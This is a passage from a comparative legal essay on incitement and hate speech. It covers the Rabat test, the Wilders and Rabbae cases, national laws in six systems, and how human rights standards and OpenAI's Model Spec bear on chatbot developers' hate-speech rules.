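The evidence on Wilders's intent is disputed. He said in one interview that he opposed Islam, not Muslims, and the trial court relied on that statement. The complainants thought it showed only that he had taken legal advice. Olivier de Frouville, a Committee member who dissented, concluded from Wilders's remarks that he intended to publicly promote hatred of "non-Western" residents.

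The content included attacks on both Islam and Muslims. Wilders called for an end to Muslim immigration, described it as an invasion and attributed crime among young Moroccans to their religion and culture. According to the complainants, his film *Fitna* combined images of terrorist attacks with images of ordinary Muslims in the street. The trial court thought one passage about a conflict and the need for self-defense came close to being criminal. De Frouville objected that a generalization about violent young Moroccans could not be criticism of Islam, because it was about people. In Wilders's favor, many of his statements were proposals for government policy, and he did not directly tell readers to attack anyone in any of the statements listed in the decision.

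There is little doubt that Wilders's remarks meet the test's extent factor. He spoke to newspapers, published online and released a film, and two of the charges together listed 28 statements. The complainants accused the court of examining his remarks separately and missing their cumulative effect. The government replied that the court had considered each remark alongside the others. Whether the audience had the means to act depended on the action. Voters could support a party that promised to close the borders, and any reader could harass a Muslim neighbor.

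Likelihood is the most difficult factor. One complainant testified that during an election campaign in 2010, a cyclist ran into her while shouting that Wilders was right and telling her to leave. Another received threats after testifying in court, and some of the messages repeated Wilders's expressions. De Frouville treated it as undisputed that Wilders's words had directly influenced some people's behavior, although the government had argued that the complainants had not shown specific consequences. The newspaper interviews took place in 2006 and 2007, so their link to the 2010 collision is not very direct, and the cyclist may have been responding to something Wilders said later.

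A judge who required strong evidence on every factor would probably acquit Wilders, because intent and likelihood are in doubt. De Frouville found enough evidence on both and concluded that Article 20(2) covered the statements. The six factors show where he and the trial court disagreed, but they don't settle how much weight to give Wilders's disclaimer or how closely an attack must follow a speech.

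### *Rabbae v. the Netherlands*

Three Dutch-Moroccan citizens, including former member of parliament Mohamed Rabbae, had joined the trial as injured parties. Each sought a symbolic euro in compensation because they mainly wanted a ruling that Wilders had committed incitement. When the court acquitted him, it declared their claims inadmissible, and they had no right to appeal. They then complained to the Committee that the Netherlands had failed to protect them as Article 20(2) requires.

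The UN Human Rights Committee held that Article 20(2) protects people as individuals and as members of groups, and that a law would be ineffective "without procedures for complaints and appropriate sanctions." It rejected the Netherlands' argument that the article only obliges states to pass legislation and gives individuals no right to complain. People who belong to the targeted group and have suffered specific consequences can therefore bring a complaint.

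These complainants still lost, because Dutch law prohibited incitement, interested people could challenge a decision not to prosecute, and an independent court had examined Wilders's statements in detail. The Committee held that the state did not also have to ensure that everyone charged with incitement "will invariably be convicted," and it did not decide whether the statements were incitement.

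Eleven of the seventeen members who took part signed separate opinions. Fabián Salvioli believed that the statements had crossed the threshold and that the Committee should have assessed them itself. Víctor Rodríguez Rescia thought that the complainants' limited role in the trial had left the court without some of the information it needed. He also doubted that ordinary civil damages would deter a public figure enough to count as a prohibition. Yuval Shany and Nigel Rodley read Article 20(2) more narrowly than the majority. They thought that it created no independent right and that the complainants should have tried a civil suit first.

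The most important criticism came from de Frouville, who saw no reason for the Committee to treat this complaint differently from those brought by speakers. When speakers complain that a state has punished them, the Committee examines their words and decides for itself whether the restriction was justified. In this case, members of the targeted group complained of an acquittal, and the Committee checked that the state had a law and a procedure, then deferred to the national court. De Frouville thought the Committee could have judged the words itself, since nobody disputed what Wilders had said.

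The majority's position is partly defensible. A defendant has a right to a fair trial, and states might convict too readily if an acquittal could put them in breach of the Covenant. But the Committee could have criticized the Dutch court's interpretation of incitement without demanding Wilders's conviction. It required states to have an effective prohibition, but by declining to criticize that interpretation, it left the line between incitement and harsh political speech largely to their courts.

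That line remained controversial. In a second prosecution, a court in The Hague convicted Wilders over his 2014 remarks about Moroccans. ARTICLE 19, which had prepared the Camden Principles, argued in *Netherlands Wilders hate speech conviction will not advance tolerance* that the conviction did not meet international standards, and warned that it would let Wilders present himself as a martyr.

### Objections to the six-factor test

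The plan does not assign weights to the factors or specify how strong the evidence must be. The United Nations partly fills this gap by telling its field staff that expression is severe enough to be criminal only if it fulfills all six criteria. A speaker's fame and large audience therefore cannot make up for a lack of intent. But it is less clear what "fulfilling" the criterion of context means, because every speech has a context and tension is a matter of degree. Two judges could apply the rule and still disagree about whether the conditions were dangerous enough.

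Defenders of the test consider this flexibility necessary. In her introduction to the plan, the High Commissioner for Human Rights wrote that incitement depends on local conditions, history and political tensions, and that an independent judiciary is therefore vital. Parmar also values the test as a practical answer to the question of when incitement should be a crime. Their defense is convincing where judges explain their decisions and defendants can appeal, but weaker where the government controls the courts, because a prosecutor there can describe almost any criticism as dangerous in its context.

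Another objection is that the plan covers only national, racial and religious hatred. Parmar points out that it does not explicitly protect people from incitement based on sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or disability. It also treats its three grounds separately, although a woman from a religious minority may face hatred because of both her sex and her religion.

The experts were interpreting existing treaties, so they could not simply add grounds to Article 20(2). States can still prohibit incitement on other grounds in their own laws if the restrictions satisfy Article 19. The Dutch law under which Wilders stood trial covered incitement based on gender, sexual orientation and disability. The six factors do not depend on the group being national, racial or religious, and Parmar suggests that the UN could develop the Rabat model to cover more people.

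A further difficulty is that the experts designed the test for criminal courts. A court usually examines particular statements by an identifiable speaker after hearing evidence from both sides. *Legal Approaches to Hate Speech Within the Internet Ecosystem* (Barata, 2025) discusses the legal scholar Robert Post's argument that this approach does not suit speech on the internet. Post thinks that when billions of people can see the same material, it may raise the probability of harm even if no one can trace a particular injury to a particular statement. A test that requires a rather direct causal link would miss such harm.

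Post also acknowledges that no existing legal framework can assess this kind of harm without drastically over-regulating speech. That is a good reason to keep the causal requirement for criminal cases, because without it a court could imprison someone for a small contribution to a general atmosphere of hatred. Barata observes that the European Court of Human Rights has already accepted looser standards in some judgments, where it relied on vague risks to society.

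Defenders can add that, besides criminal law, the plan recommends civil remedies, education, support for minority media and self-regulation by journalists. These measures can address harm that no prosecutor could trace to one speaker. However, the plan sets a threshold only for criminal offenses. A person deciding whether speech justifies a civil suit, a public correction or no response can consider the same six factors, but must decide how much evidence is enough.

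## How countries read the same two articles differently

National legislatures and courts decide most hate speech questions, and many of them had settled views on free speech before their governments joined the Covenant. A few governments recorded their disagreement with Article 20 when they joined. Others accepted its clause on hatred without qualification but still have very different laws.

### Reservations to Article 20

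In 2017 the Centre for Civil and Political Rights counted seventeen states with reservations to Article 20, and it listed ten of the reservations as limited to war propaganda. The other seven states were Australia, Malta, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Probably fewer than seven still had a reservation about hatred, since Norway's names only the first paragraph, which covers war propaganda, and Switzerland withdrew the part of its reservation that concerned hatred in 1995, after passing a criminal law against racial discrimination. But Belgium and Luxembourg, which the Centre lists under war propaganda, also declared that they would apply the whole of Article 20 together with the freedoms of belief, expression and assembly.

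Australia, Malta, New Zealand and the United Kingdom reserved the right not to pass legislation, or further legislation, to carry out the clause on hatred, but they did not reject the clause itself. Australia, for example, told the United Nations that it had already legislated on the subject. All four countries prohibit some expressions of racial hatred, so their reservations mainly let them decide whether their existing laws go far enough.

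The reservation in the United States' *Reservations and Declarations* is broader, because it also prevents Congress from using Article 20 to gain extra power to restrict speech. In a separate declaration, the United States urged other countries to avoid restricting speech even where the Covenant permits restrictions. Eleven European states objected to other American reservations and understandings, mostly because of the death penalty for crimes committed by minors. None of the eleven objected to the reservation on Article 20 or formally called it incompatible with the treaty's purpose, though their silence doesn't prove that they agreed with it.

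Some states qualified Article 19 instead. India applies the paragraph on restrictions in line with its own constitution, which allows limits on speech for reasons the Covenant does not list, such as protecting friendly relations with foreign states. France and Belgium tied Article 19 to the European Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty with its own court.

Germany, France, Canada and South Africa have no reservation to Article 20(2), so reservations help explain why American law is unusual but not why the other four differ from one another.

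### The United States

The leading American case on incitement is the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The reporter's film showed hooded men, some of them armed, around a burning cross. In a speech, the leader warned of possible revenge if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court continued what he called the suppression of white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

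The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and found the law unconstitutional because it punished people for advocating violence in the abstract. A government may prohibit such advocacy only when it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. The Court distinguished teaching that violence is morally justified from preparing a group to commit it.

This test resembles the Rabat factors of intent and likelihood, but it protects much more speech. A broadcast meant to make listeners detest their neighbors is protected even if it succeeds, because it does not incite a lawless act. The leaflet urging landlords to reject tenants of one religion encourages them to break the law, since American law prohibits such discrimination. It would still be protected unless the landlords were likely to act on it almost at once.

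A second case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *R. A. V. v. City of St. Paul, Minnesota* (1992), limits how a government can restrict even speech that the First Amendment does not protect. Prosecutors accused several teenagers of taping together a cross from broken chair legs and burning it in a black family's yard. The city charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger or alarm "on the basis of race, color, creed, religion or gender." Minnesota's highest court had interpreted the ordinance to cover only "fighting words," meaning expression that itself inflicts injury or tends to provoke immediate violence, which governments may generally punish.

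All nine justices agreed that the ordinance was invalid, but four did not join the majority's reasoning. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that a government that may ban libel may not ban only the libel that criticizes it. St. Paul had made a similar mistake by punishing fighting words only on particular subjects. In practice, Scalia added, people arguing for racial tolerance could use fighting words that their opponents could not. The city could have charged the teenagers under ordinary laws against arson, threats or property damage.

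Article 20(2) also singles out certain subjects. If Congress copied it into federal law, a defendant could challenge the law under *R.A.V.* even if it covered only incitement that *Brandenburg* lets governments punish. The defendant might not win, because the Court allows a government to single out some speech within an unprotected category for the same reason that the whole category is unprotected. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), for example, it held that a state may ban cross burning intended to intimidate because it is an especially threatening form of intimidation.

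The rule against favoring one viewpoint has not weakened since then. In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for a counselor who challenged Colorado's ban on talk therapy intended to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban* (2026), the majority held that the law discriminated based on viewpoint. A ban on demeaning statements about a group would face the same objection, although this case did not concern hate speech.

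### Germany

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code punishes people who incite hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or who call for violent or arbitrary measures against it. It also punishes attacks on human dignity that insult, maliciously malign or defame such a group. In either case, the speech must be capable of disturbing the public peace. The anti-discrimination organization BUG explains in *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code* that the first subsection originally named only segments of the population, but European Union law required Germany to also cover incitement against individual members of groups.

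The reference to dignity reflects the first article of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, which makes human dignity inviolable. The Federal Constitutional Court has interpreted the term narrowly in this context. In 2010, it overturned the convictions of far-right activists in Augsburg who had put up a poster for a campaign to send foreigners home. The court held that a speaker attacks a group's dignity only by denying that its members have a right to live as equals in the community. Demanding that foreigners leave does not necessarily do this, so the lower courts needed to examine the poster's wording and context more carefully.

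German courts are much less tolerant of Holocaust denial. Section 130(3) makes it a crime to publicly deny, approve of or downplay the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace. In one case, authorities required the organizers of a far-right meeting with the British Holocaust denier David Irving to prevent anyone from denying the persecution of the Jews. The Constitutional Court upheld this condition in 1994 because denial is a false statement of fact, and the right to free opinion does not protect statements that a speaker knows to be false or that evidence has proved false. France made a similar distinction between fact and opinion in *Faurisson*.

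Another subsection punishes glorifying or justifying Nazi rule in a way that violates its victims' dignity and disturbs the peace. The Basic Law normally requires laws that restrict opinions to be general, not directed at one viewpoint. In the *Wunsiedel* decision of 2009, which arose from a planned march in memory of Rudolf Hess, the Constitutional Court admitted that the subsection failed this requirement. It upheld the law anyway, treating the Basic Law as a deliberate rejection of Nazism that justified one exception. But it also held that the state may not ban ideas, even Nazi ones, just because they are repugnant. A ban must prevent a more concrete danger, such as intimidation or a threat to peace.

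In two 2018 decisions, the Court let a conviction for Holocaust denial stand but overturned one for downplaying Nazi crimes, because the lower courts had not shown that the statements threatened the public peace. A statement does not threaten the public peace merely because it "poisons" the intellectual climate or offends people's sense of history.

Lawmakers have kept expanding section 130 or proposing additions. Since 2022, it has also covered denying or grossly trivializing other genocides and war crimes, if the statement is likely to incite hatred or violence and disturb the peace. *RefE Schutz des Gemeinwesens* (2026), a ministry draft, proposed letting courts temporarily bar people from standing for election if they are sentenced to at least six months in prison for incitement. The Kriminalpolitischer Kreis' *Stellungnahme zu dem „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches*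 (2026) criticized the draft's main purpose, harsher punishment for attacks on people who serve the public, as merely symbolic.

In August 2026, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, proposed making it a crime to deny Israel's right to exist (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Strafbewehrung der Leugnung des Existenzrechts des Staates Israel*, 2026). It explained in a related paper that the existing offense of publicly inciting crime requires a call for a sufficiently specific act, which such a denial usually lacks. Denying a state's right to exist is not necessarily an attack on a national or religious group, so the Covenant would not always require such a ban, and Germany would have to defend it under the three-part test.

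### France

German prosecutors have to show that a denial of the Holocaust could disturb the peace. France's Gayssot Act has no such condition, and it allows up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld the Act in 2016. A convicted Holocaust denier had challenged it as unequal because it protected the memory of Nazi crimes but not of other atrocities. The Council replied that denying these crimes itself incites racism and antisemitism. It also took into account that the crimes had taken place partly on French territory. A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove that a particular denial was likely to stir up hatred, because the law presumes it. Evatt and Kretzmer had criticized this presumption in *Faurisson*.

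The Council has been stricter when parliament tries to decide history itself. In 2012, it struck down a law against denying genocides recognized by French legislation, which would have covered the Armenian genocide. Since 2017, French law has also punished the denial or gross trivialization of certain other atrocities, but only if a French or international court has convicted someone of the crime. The Council removed a provision that would have allowed prosecution without such a judgment. A historian may still find it strange that a criminal judgment can place an event beyond dispute.

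Besides denial, the French press law of 1881, as amended, punishes incitement to discrimination, hatred or violence, and public insults against people because of their religion. It does not protect religions themselves. In 2007, a Paris court acquitted the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* over cartoons of Muhammad because they did not attack Muslims as a group. By contrast, French courts fined the commentator Éric Zemmour €3,000 for 2016 television remarks in which he argued that Muslims should have to choose between Islam and France.

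These laws were written for human speakers, but French prosecutors have also invoked the offense of denial in a criminal case over posts by the chatbot Grok.

### Canada

James Keegstra taught high school students in Alberta that Jews were responsible for wars, revolutions and economic crises, and he expected them to repeat these claims in exams. Prosecutors charged him with willfully promoting hatred against an identifiable group, an offense that does not apply to private conversation. In *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the offense by four votes to three.

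The majority accepted that Canada's constitution protected Keegstra's speech, since it was an attempt to convey meaning and was not violent. It then asked whether the restriction was reasonable in a free and democratic society. Chief Justice Brian Dickson argued that hate propaganda harms its targets' sense of worth and can gradually persuade others that the targeted group is inferior. He cited Article 20 of the Covenant and the constitution's commitment to equality and multiculturalism as evidence that preventing this harm was important. He declined to follow the American cases.

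Dickson found the offense narrow enough because "hatred" meant only intense and extreme emotion, and prosecutors had to prove that the speaker intended to promote it or knew that the speech would almost certainly do so. The law also offered defenses, including truth. Justice Beverley McLachlin dissented. She thought "hatred" remained subjective, the law might deter legitimate speech, and a trial would give a bigot publicity. She pointed out that Germany had prosecuted hate speech before the Nazis took power, but this had not stopped them.

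*Saskatchewan (Human Rights Commission) v. Whatcott* (2013) concerned a civil law, which doesn't require proof that the speaker intended to promote hatred. William Whatcott had distributed flyers attacking gay people. Saskatchewan's human rights code prohibited material that exposed people to hatred on certain grounds, or that "ridicules, belittles or otherwise affronts the dignity of" them. The Supreme Court unanimously struck out the quoted words. It reasoned that ridicule can hurt people without encouraging others to discriminate against them, so banning it did not serve the law's purpose and restricted too much speech.

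The Court kept the ban on exposing people to hatred but limited it to extreme expressions of "detestation" and "vilification." A judge must ask whether a reasonable person who knew the context would expect the material to expose people to such hatred. By this test, the Court held that two of Whatcott's four flyers broke the law. Under the revised code, a demeaning joke about an ethnic group would usually be lawful, but a text that presented its members as subhuman criminals might not be.

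Canada has since moved closer to the European countries on Holocaust denial. In 2022, Parliament made it a crime to willfully promote antisemitism by condoning, denying or downplaying the Holocaust, except in private conversation. Unlike the Gayssot Act, this offense requires proof that the speaker willfully promoted antisemitism. In September 2025, the government introduced Bill C-9, which proposed defining hatred in the Criminal Code and making it an offense to promote hatred through certain terrorist or Nazi symbols.

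### South Africa

The right to free expression in South Africa's constitution does not extend to incitement of imminent violence, or to advocacy of hatred based on race, ethnicity, gender or religion that amounts to incitement to cause harm. This wording is close to Article 20. An equality law passed in 2000 went further by covering more groups and prohibiting words that a reasonable person would take as showing a clear intention to be hurtful, be harmful or promote hatred.

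In 2008, the South African journalist Jon Qwelane published a newspaper column that condemned gay people and compared same-sex marriage to marriage with animals. The country's human rights commission sued him after readers complained. The Constitutional Court decided the case, *Qwelane v. South African Human Rights Commission* (2021), unanimously a few months after his death.

The Court struck out the word "hurtful" because it found the term vague and reasoned that speech can hurt a person's feelings without damaging the group's position in society. It upheld the rest of the provision, but only for speech that both promotes hatred and is harmful or incites harm. The constitution's list of unprotected speech does not mention sexual orientation, so the Court had to decide whether the restriction was justified. It found the restriction justified given the history of discrimination and violence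 against gay people, and held that the column was hate speech.

Context can also favor the speaker. In 2024, South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal found that a politician had not committed hate speech by singing an anti-apartheid song whose words call for the killing of white farmers. It said a reasonable listener would understand the song as political theater with a historical meaning, not as an instruction. The Constitutional Court declined in 2025 to hear an appeal. In May 2024, President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a law that creates a specific crime of hate speech, to take effect on a date the president proclaims.

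### The European Court of Human Rights

France and Germany are also subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention rather than the Covenant. Article 10 of the Convention protects expression and subjects restrictions to a similar three-part test, but the Convention has no equivalent of the Covenant's Article 20(2).

Richard Handyside published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren that included frank advice about sex. English authorities seized copies, and a court fined him £50 for obscenity. In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights made its most famous statement on speech, that free expression also protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" the state or part of the population. It still upheld the fine, because countries had different views on morals and England was entitled to a margin of appreciation,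 meaning some discretion in how it applied the right.

The Court usually gives states a narrow margin to restrict political debate and a wider one to protect morals or religious feelings. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), it upheld a €480 fine for a woman who had insulted the Prophet Muhammad at a seminar, accepting the Austrian courts' view that they were protecting religious peace. The UN Human Rights Committee, which rejects both the margin and blasphemy laws, might well have decided the case differently.

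The Court skips this balancing when it directly applies Article 17 of the Convention, which prevents people from using their rights to destroy the rights of others. It then dismisses the complaint without asking whether the punishment was necessary. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), it applied Article 17 against an author whom French courts had convicted of denying the Holocaust, reasoning that denial aims to rehabilitate Nazism and accuse the victims of falsifying history. In *Norwood v. the United Kingdom* (2004), it did the same to a far-right activist whose window poster linked all Muslims with the September 11 attacks.

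The UN Human Rights Committee applied the necessity test in *Faurisson*. This approach is preferable because a court that skips the test never has to explain whether the punishment was excessive. In more recent Holocaust denial cases, the European Court has often considered necessity as well, though with the same result.

In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court's Grand Chamber held by ten votes to seven that Switzerland had violated the freedom of expression of Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician. He had told audiences in Switzerland that the Armenian genocide was "an international lie." He did not dispute that massacres and deportations had taken place, but he denied that they were genocide. Swiss courts had convicted him under a law against denying genocide.

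The majority treated his statements as political speech on a matter of public interest and did not find that they called for hatred of Armenians. It saw no serious tension between Turks and Armenians in Switzerland, and no direct link between Switzerland and events in the Ottoman Empire ninety years earlier. It distinguished the Holocaust cases, reasoning that denial in countries that experienced Nazi crimes implies antisemitism and hostility to democracy, even when the speaker presents it as impartial research.

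The Court's distinction between denying the Holocaust and denying other genocides is partly convincing. Holocaust denial has long been associated with organized antisemitism, and a court can consider that. But people can also spread hatred by denying other genocides, and the dissenting judges objected that a human right to protection should not weaken with distance from the crime. A consistent court would examine the speaker's intent and the likely effect in both kinds of case. The Court did this for Perinçek, but it largely presumes both intent and effect when someone denies the Holocaust.

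The European Court of Human Rights has not produced a general rule on hate speech. In *Countering online hate speech*, Nave (2025) finds no legally binding definition in European human rights law, and argues that the Court acknowledges the importance of social context and the victims' perspective but does not consider them consistently. The Court lets states punish Holocaust denial but does not require them to. In 2007, Spain's Constitutional Court struck down a ban on simply denying genocide.

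### Three statements under six systems

Suppose an adult publicly posts three statements. The first denies the Holocaust, the second insults all followers of a religion without urging anyone to act, and the third calls on a crowd to attack people immediately. The table gives the likely outcome in each system, though the exact words and circumstances could change the outcome.

| System | Denial of the Holocaust | General insult to a religious group | Call for imminent violence |
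|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Protected | Protected | Punishable if the speaker intends violence and it is likely |
| Germany | Crime if it could disturb the public peace | Crime only if it attacks human dignity and could disturb the public peace | Crime |
| France | Crime | Crime if it insults the believers, not just their religion | Crime |
| Canada | Crime if it willfully promotes antisemitism | Usually lawful unless it expresses extreme hatred | Crime |
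| South Africa | No specific ban, but unlawful if it meets the hate speech test | Usually lawful unless it promotes hatred and is harmful or incites harm | Unprotected, and punishable |
| European Court | States may punish it | States may punish serious attacks on believers | States may punish it and may have a duty to act |

All six systems allow punishment for the third statement. In *Beizaras and Levickas v. Lithuania* (2020), the European Court even found a violation where prosecutors had refused to investigate Facebook comments that called for violence against a gay couple.

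Countries also partly agree on the second statement. Courts in Canada and South Africa removed words from their laws that had made ridicule or hurt feelings enough to break them, and the German court requires more than contempt to find an attack on dignity. A judge in any of these countries would ask how the insult affects the group's standing. France is stricter, since its law against insulting a group does not require proof that the insult incites anyone.

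### Why the results differ

History explains much of the first column. Germany carried out the Holocaust, and French officials helped deport Jews from France, so Holocaust denial has a political meaning in both countries that it may lack elsewhere. South African judges interpret racial speech in light of apartheid. But a violent history does not always lead to stricter laws. Americans have used burning crosses to terrorize black families for generations, and the Supreme Court still struck down St. Paul's ordinance.

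Differences over dignity matter too. German and South African courts treat dignity as a constitutional value that the state must protect, even against private speakers, and Canadian judges give similar weight to equality. American courts mainly apply the First Amendment as a limit on government. But a commitment to dignity doesn't determine the result, since the Canadian court struck out the words that prohibited affronts to dignity.

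The most important difference is probably how much judges trust the state to choose which speech to punish. In *Brandenburg*, Justice William O. Douglas argued that the U.S. Supreme Court had repeatedly exaggerated threats from radicals that were "often loud but always puny." If he was right, even a well-written hate speech law is dangerous, since officials will eventually use it against unpopular critics. Dickson was more confident that a narrow definition, defenses and independent courts could prevent such misuse.

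People within a country also disagree about this. In Germany, a motion in the Bundestag called for a review of how authorities search homes and seize digital devices in section 130 investigations. Even a narrowly written law may deter speech if police can search a person's home long before a court decides whether the post was criminal.

Comparisons between countries usually depend on which of these risks the author considers more serious. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) ranked the United States first and the European Union second among six jurisdictions for protecting free speech in generative AI, and criticized the EU's broad hate speech rules. Their ranking measures how well the law protects speakers, so protecting people from incitement does not raise a country's rank. A ranking based on Article 20(2) would probably place the United States much lower.

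The UN Human Rights Committee could reduce these differences by applying its own standards more strictly. Its position on memory laws may conflict with the Gayssot Act and parts of section 130. But the Committee cannot force France or Germany to repeal a law. Both governments can also point out that the European Court, whose judgments bind them, has repeatedly accepted convictions for Holocaust denial.

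## Why a treaty for states is applied to AI companies, and how their hate-speech rules compare

A developer that offers the same chatbot in Berlin, Toronto and Houston faces a different hate speech law in each city. Those laws prohibit some texts but rarely provide guidance on the rest. The Covenant binds only states, so people who apply it to developers rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011.

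### From states to companies

The Guiding Principles describe respect for human rights as "a global standard of expected conduct for all business enterprises." *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) notes that the principles refer chiefly to a group of core human rights documents that includes the Covenant. A company has a responsibility, though not a treaty duty, to avoid infringing people's rights, look for and reduce harm its products might cause, and offer a remedy to the people affected.

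Under Principle 23, companies in countries whose laws conflict with human rights should obey local law but look for ways to honor human rights as far as they can. Suppose a government makes it a crime to mock a religion's doctrines and orders a developer to block such jokes. The developer could challenge the order in court, interpret it narrowly, apply the block only in that country and tell users there why the chatbot refused. If it adopted the ban worldwide to save trouble, it would not be following the principle.

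The principle helps less when national law leaves the choice to the company. An American court could not punish a user for the demeaning joke in request 3, but a developer may still refuse to write it. It is debatable whether that refusal infringes the user's rights. A state that fines people for a joke makes them afraid to tell it, while a user whose request is refused can still write the joke or try another chatbot. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama reply that the responsibility to protect expression is arguably greater in an industry with few companies, because users have few alternatives. That is convincing if all the leading chatbots refuse to set out a widely held political view, but much less so if they refuse to write one joke.

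The developer also has to consider the people a text attacks. If a chatbot writes the leaflet in request 4 and the neighbors act on it, the developer may have contributed to a serious violation of the ethnic group's rights. A company that follows the Guiding Principles therefore can't assume that either refusing or complying is automatically safe.

### Kaye's standard for company rules

In June 2018, David Kaye, then the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended that social media companies use human rights law as the standard for deciding what to remove. Douek (2019), in *New U.N. Report on Online Hate Speech*, wrote that the idea had been "fairly out of the mainstream" before Kaye's recommendation, but thought that this had since changed.

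Kaye applied the idea to hate speech in a 2019 report to the United Nations. He accepted that companies do not have the obligations of governments, but argued that their effect on human rights requires them to consider the same kinds of questions governments do. Facebook's failure to address incitement against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, had shown how serious that effect could be. He also thought human rights law would help companies explain their decisions to governments and give the public a shared vocabulary for making claims against companies.

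Kaye found most companies' definitions of hate speech difficult to understand. The messaging app WeChat, for example, banned content that was hateful "in our reasonable opinion," which tells users little about what the company will remove. Longer rules did not always help, because some were so dense that they created new confusion. He wanted each company's policy to answer four questions:

1. Which people or groups does the policy protect?
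2. What harm makes hate speech a violation?
3. Which specific kinds of content does the company prohibit?
4. Are there users to whom the rules do not apply?

On the first question, Kaye recommended "the broadest possible protection" in keeping with changes in law and social norms. On the second, he suggested that companies consider how hateful expression can incite violence, invade privacy or stop other people from speaking or voting. On the third, he asked companies to say how they treat incitement under Article 20(2) and what else they count as hate speech, and to publish "a kind of case law" showing how they apply their categories. On the fourth, he said that journalists who report on hate speech need protection, but that politicians should normally follow the same rules as everyone else.

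Kaye thought the six Rabat factors "should have weight" in companies' decisions too, though a company need not apply them as a criminal court would. He also thought a company could restrict more speech than human rights law allows, provided it explained its reasons in advance. For example, a company might prohibit a derogatory term for a national, racial or religious group. Human rights law would not allow a restriction on the word alone, so the company should explain why it has chosen a stricter rule.

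Because of that concession, a developer could have its chatbot refuse to write demeaning ethnic jokes and still follow Kaye's approach, if it explained the rule and showed that the rule was necessary. Another developer could allow some of those jokes. Kaye's standard limits the reasons companies can give and exposes them to criticism, but it doesn't require them all to reach the same result.

### Can a company follow rules written for a state?

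Susan Benesch, a scholar of dangerous speech, has objected that a company is not a country. Some of the Covenant's terms do fit companies badly. A developer has no national security of its own to protect, and no elected parliament votes on its rules. Kaye accepted part of this objection, writing that companies are in no position to assess threats to national security or public order and should restrict hate speech on those grounds only when a state lawfully orders them to.

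The legality condition is also hard to apply to companies. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues treat a public, detailed written policy as a company's equivalent of a law. Such a policy lets people find out what the rules are, but it does not replace the public debate that should precede a law or the independent court that can strike one down. A user who thinks a chatbot's refusal was unfair can usually appeal only to the company.

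Another objection is that companies have freedom of expression too, as Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama acknowledge. A newspaper that rejects an article does not violate the writer's rights, and a church could reasonably offer a chatbot that refuses to mock its faith. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot sold as a general writing tool, because few people would think the company endorsed every cover letter or short story its model wrote. But the developer still has some claim to decide what its product will write, because it composes the text in a way that a social media platform does not compose its users' posts.

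The law professor Evelyn Aswad has proposed a procedure that answers much of Benesch's concern, and Kaye adopted it in his report to the United Nations. A company should first evaluate the tools that would protect people without interfering with speech, then identify the tool that intrudes least, and finally assess whether the measure it chose works and demonstrate that it does. A company can do this without the powers of a state. It also keeps its freedom of expression, because the procedure is voluntary and the company still makes the final decision.

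For request 3, a developer might offer a joke about the user's own friends instead of one that demeans an ethnic group. If it refuses altogether, Aswad's last step requires evidence that refusing prevents harm, which would be hard to get because a developer seldom learns what people do with a text after they close the chat. Kaye pointed out that social media companies can also label posts, slow their spread or limit them to certain countries. A developer has more reason to intervene early because it has fewer options once a user has copied the text.

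### What the developers' rules say

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizes the February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models. The platform rules, which users cannot override, included "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups." A separate rule barred models from contributing to extremist agendas that promote violence. The leaflet in request 4 would break at least one of these rules.

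Another platform rule in the Model Spec required models to comply with applicable laws and not to produce illegal content. A post denying the Holocaust may be criminal for a user in France and legal for one in the United States, so the model would need to identify which country's law applies. The rule is also simpler than Principle 23, under which companies should obey the law but still look for ways to honor human rights when the two conflict.

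OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 so that models could use better judgment in situations their instructions do not address, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The values include being faithful to human intent, minimizing harm and facilitating human agency. If a user asks for a demeaning joke, the user's intent favors writing it, while the possible harm to the group favors refusing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, noted that the values often conflict and judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have made a major change to how it wants its models to handle hateful requests.

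Mowshowitz also criticized many of the new examples because their answers were too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Kaye had asked companies for a kind of case law for much the same reason. An example about a violent threat would give a user almost no guidance on request 2, the post calling for an end to immigration from countries of one religion.

OpenAI says it does not want to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because that would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." OpenAI appeals to human autonomy and intellectual freedom, which are close to the values behind Article 19. But it cannot avoid moral judgment entirely, because a rule against hateful content requires someone to decide which groups deserve protection and what counts as hateful.

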